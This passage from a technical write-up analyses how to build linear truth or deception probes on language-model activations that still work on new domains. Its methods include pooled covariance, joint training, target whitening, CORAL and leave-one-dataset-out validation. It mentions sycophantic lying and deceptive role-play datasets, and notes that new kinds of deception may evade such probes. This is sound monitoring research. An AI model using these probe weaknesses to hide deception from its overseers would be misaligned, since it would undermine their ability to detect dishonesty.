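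Subtracting only the overall mean of each class would leave the distances between datasets in the covariance matrix. Those distances can be very large but cover at most a few directions, so they would dominate the average variance that sets the scale of shrinkage. Computing the difference between the true and false means within each dataset, then averaging, also keeps differences between datasets out of the resulting direction. If 70% of the city statements were true but only 30% of the Spanish translations were, a single mean difference over all the statements would point partly from Spanish towards cities.

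In the running example, the nuisance feature in the city statements moves activations along (0.6, 0.8), and the one in the statements about Spanish words moves them along (0, 1). The average of the two covariance matrices is [[0.97, 0.96], [0.96, 3.53]], which gives a corrected direction proportional to (3.53, −0.96):

| Probe | Accuracy on cities | Accuracy on Spanish words |
| --- | --- | --- |
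| Plain δ | 77.9% | 97.7% |
| Corrected with the city covariance | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Corrected with the pooled covariance | 86.0% | 90.8% |

The pooled probe has the highest worst-case accuracy across the two datasets, though it is not the most accurate on either. It does not protect against a nuisance feature that is constant in both.

Pooling also makes the covariance estimate more stable. *Transfer learning via Regularized Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2025) compares a pooled covariance matrix with separate matrices for each source dataset, in a method that combines the resulting directions into one classifier. Separate matrices can be better when every dataset is large compared with the number of dimensions, because they give a more varied set of directions to combine. The pooled matrix is safer when the dimensions greatly outnumber the examples, as they usually do in truth datasets.

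Shrinkage is still necessary with more data. Pooling the five basic types of truth in the data of Ying and colleagues gives about 8,800 statements, which is close to the model's 8,192 dimensions. At that ratio, unregularized LDA would do little better than chance.

### Training on all domains at once

Fitting one probe to several datasets has a further effect when the mean difference varies between them. Suppose K datasets are the same size with balanced classes, and each has been centred on its own mean. Least squares on ±1 labels then gives

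w ∝ (Σ̄ + ¼C)⁻¹δ̄,

where Σ̄ is the average within-class covariance, δ̄ is the average mean difference, and C is the covariance matrix of the K mean differences around δ̄. The term ¼C lowers the weight on any feature whose gap between true and false statements changes from one dataset to another, in the same way that Σ̄ lowers the weight on nuisance features.

The earlier example of a consistent spurious feature had mean differences of (2, 0.6) on plain statements and (2, −0.6) on negated ones, with within-class variances of 1 and 0.04. With equal numbers of plain and negated datasets, the spurious gap averages to zero and the probe gives the feature no weight. With three plain datasets for every negated one, the gap doesn't cancel, and correcting with Σ̄ alone gives 96% accuracy on plain statements and 46% on negated ones. Adding ¼C to Σ̄ gives 91% and 71%.

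Ying and colleagues trained one logistic regression probe on all domains, and it did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. The domains included sycophantic lying, where probes trained on the basic types of truth had failed, and the dataset in which the user asks the model to play a dishonest person. So the model has a direction that separates honest from dishonest statements in all these datasets, though training on only one of them usually fails to find it.

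They then removed this direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the procedure several times. The accuracy of the first direction ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next four also did well across domains. These five directions are exactly orthogonal, which is evidence against the idea that orthogonal probes must represent different kinds of truth. After removing the general directions, the researchers still found others that worked on one domain and were close to chance on the rest.

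Joint training used labelled examples from every domain, so the result does not show that the probe would work on an unseen kind of lie. Azizian and colleagues came closer to testing this by training on six tasks and testing on the seventh, and performance dropped substantially whichever task was held out. More varied training data may help, since Liu and colleagues, as summarized by Ying and colleagues, found robust transfer after training on more than 40 datasets. But Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may still evade a broadly trained probe.

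### Whitening with unlabelled target data

Unlabelled statements from the new domain are usually much easier to collect than labelled ones. They are enough to estimate the new total covariance Σₓ′, which gives the same LDA direction as the within-class covariance. If the mean difference δ has not changed, a researcher can estimate δ from the labelled training data and Σₓ′ from the unlabelled new data, and the probe Σₓ′⁻¹δ is optimal on the new domain. This direction does not depend on how many of the new statements are true.

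This fixes the case where a correction learned on cities failed on Spanish words. The means for Spanish words are still ±(1, 0), and the new within-class covariance is diagonal with entries 0.25 and 4.25. The total covariance is diagonal with entries 1.25 and 4.25. Applying its inverse to the difference between the means, (2, 0), gives (1.6, 0), so the probe again depends only on the first coordinate, and accuracy rises from 74.8% to 97.7%.

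The method can fail badly when the mean difference does change. With the old δ and the new total covariance, the Sherman–Morrison formula (for inverting a matrix plus a product of two vectors) gives the gap between the average scores on balanced new data as

δ′ᵀΣₓ′⁻¹δ = δ′ᵀΣ′⁻¹δ / (1 + ¼Δ′²),

where Δ′ is the largest separation that a linear probe can reach on the new data. The denominator is large when true and false statements are easy to separate. In that case the truth signal contributes a lot of variance to the unlabelled data, and whitening suppresses it like any other source of variance. When δ and δ′ point the same way this does no harm, because it only rescales the probe. Otherwise the probe loses much of its signal and keeps the noise.

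For example, suppose the new within-class covariance is 0.25 times the identity, and δ′ has the same length as δ = (2, 0) but points 45 degrees away from it. The plain probe still has 92% accuracy, but whitening with the new total covariance lowers its accuracy to 65%.

The method also fails when a spurious feature is reversed. In the example with plain and negated statements, whitening with negated statements gives 43% accuracy, compared with 82% for plain δ. No amount of unlabelled data can reveal a complete reversal of the mean difference, because δ′ and −δ′ produce the same total covariance.

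### Earlier methods from computer vision

Researchers in computer vision developed similar methods for classifiers that had to work on images from a new camera or website. *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2015) introduced correlation alignment, or CORAL, which whitens the labelled source data and then multiplies them by the square root of the target covariance. This gives them the same correlations as the target data. A standard classifier trained on the result can be applied directly to the target data.

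Sun, Feng and Saenko (2016), in *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, apply the same idea to LDA. With source covariance C_S and target covariance C_T, the weights are

w = C_T^−½ C_S^−½ δ.

The formula reuses the mean difference after whitening, so it is optimal when the whitened differences match in both domains. The stated assumption, however, is that the original differences match, and in that case C_T⁻¹δ is the better choice. In the example with cities and Spanish words, the CORAL direction built from the two within-class covariances is 96.3% accurate, close to the ideal 97.7%.

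Across 12 pairs of image collections, CORAL raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 46.7%. In an object detection test, Sun and colleagues combined class means from one source with covariances from another. One detector had a mean average precision of 66.5 with its own domain's covariance but 37.7 with the covariance of 10,000 general photographs. The covariance of a large but unrelated body of text could be just as unsuitable for a truth probe.

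Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, whiten each training domain separately and fit one classifier to all of them. They require the classifier to give a neutral output at each domain's mean, so that a shift in the mean has little effect on its predictions. They whiten a new domain with the average of the training domains' whitening matrices, or with the new domain's own covariance if unlabelled examples are available.

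As one would expect from pooling, their classifier is guaranteed to have the best worst-case performance when new domains may change freely along directions in which the training domains already vary, but only to a limited extent along others. They also found that refitting only the last linear layer of an image network, with some data from the new domain, often did about as well as retraining the whole network. As with joint training of truth probes, a good linear classifier was already possible with the features, but it could not be found from the original training data alone.

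Direct tests of target whitening on truth probes appear to be missing from the literature. The nearest work on language models uses unlabelled data in other ways:

- *FacLens* (2024) predicts from a question's activations whether a model will answer incorrectly. To transfer the probe between models, it learns features whose distributions match in both.
- *TruthPrInt* (2025) detects hallucinations in models that process both images and text, and aligns low-dimensional subspaces of the training and test activations.
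- *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) fine-tunes the model that supplies the activations on text from the new domain. This raised a hallucination probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.75 to 0.89 for Gemma-2-9B. The text had to be free of errors, so someone still had to know that it was correct.

Because none of these methods isolates the covariance, they cannot settle how often the mean difference stays stable enough for target whitening to help.

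### Choosing the amount of correction

With several labelled datasets, a researcher can choose the shrinkage weight λ or the L2 penalty by its performance on whole datasets that the probe has not been trained on:

1. Set aside at least one dataset for the final test.
2. For each candidate value, train on all the remaining datasets except one and record the AUROC on the dataset left out. Repeat until every dataset has been left out once.
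3. Choose the value with the highest average AUROC, or with the highest minimum if a single bad failure would be costly.
4. Refit the probe on all the datasets except the final test set, using the chosen value.

Closely related datasets, such as "cities" and its negations, should be left out together if the probe will be used on unfamiliar material. Expressing the amount of shrinkage relative to the average variance of the activations makes settings comparable between layers.

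Random held-out statements usually favour too much correction. They do reveal errors in estimating Σ, but they have the same nuisance and spurious features as the training data, so they reward a probe for exploiting patterns that may not exist elsewhere. With known covariances, the probe (Σ + cI)⁻¹δ trained on cities gives:

| Shrinkage c | Held-out city statements | Spanish words |
| --- | --- | --- |
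| 0 (full correction) | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| 1 | 92.8% | 80.7% |
| 4 | 86.4% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 95.6% |
| no correction (plain δ) | 77.9% | 97.7% |

Someone who validates on city statements would choose c = 0, which is the worst choice for the Spanish words.

The gap between the two kinds of validation can be large. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes for intent rather than truth in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes had an AUROC of 0.998 on data like the training data. When the paper retrained them on 28 datasets and tested them on the 29th, the best type of probe averaged 0.918. If the scores were Gaussian, their separation would fall from about 4.1 to 2.0. The ranking of probe types also changed from one held-out dataset to the next, so choosing a type based on a single held-out dataset would be unreliable.

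*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) gives an example of the cause. Its probes estimate language learners' proficiency from their writing. Examiners set different topics at different levels, so a probe can use the topic as a proxy for skill, and a random split does not expose this. The paper notes that testing on a whole held-out collection lowers the score of a probe that relies on topic, but does not stop the probe from learning to do so.

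Choosing the correction strength by leaving out datasets can favour more correction as well as less. It favours more when the spurious features are noisy within each class or the same nuisance features appear in every dataset. Ying and colleagues chose a weak penalty this way, which suited their five similarly worded domains, but the held-out results did not predict the failure on sycophantic lying. The held-out datasets need to differ from each other about as much as the data the probe will eventually be used on differs from all of them.

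The threshold also needs to be calibrated across datasets. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and tried to keep the share of wrong answers accepted on the seventh below 30%. With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and 69% or more on the worst fifth of tasks. A method that calibrates the threshold across separate tasks reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of correct answers, compared with 52% before.
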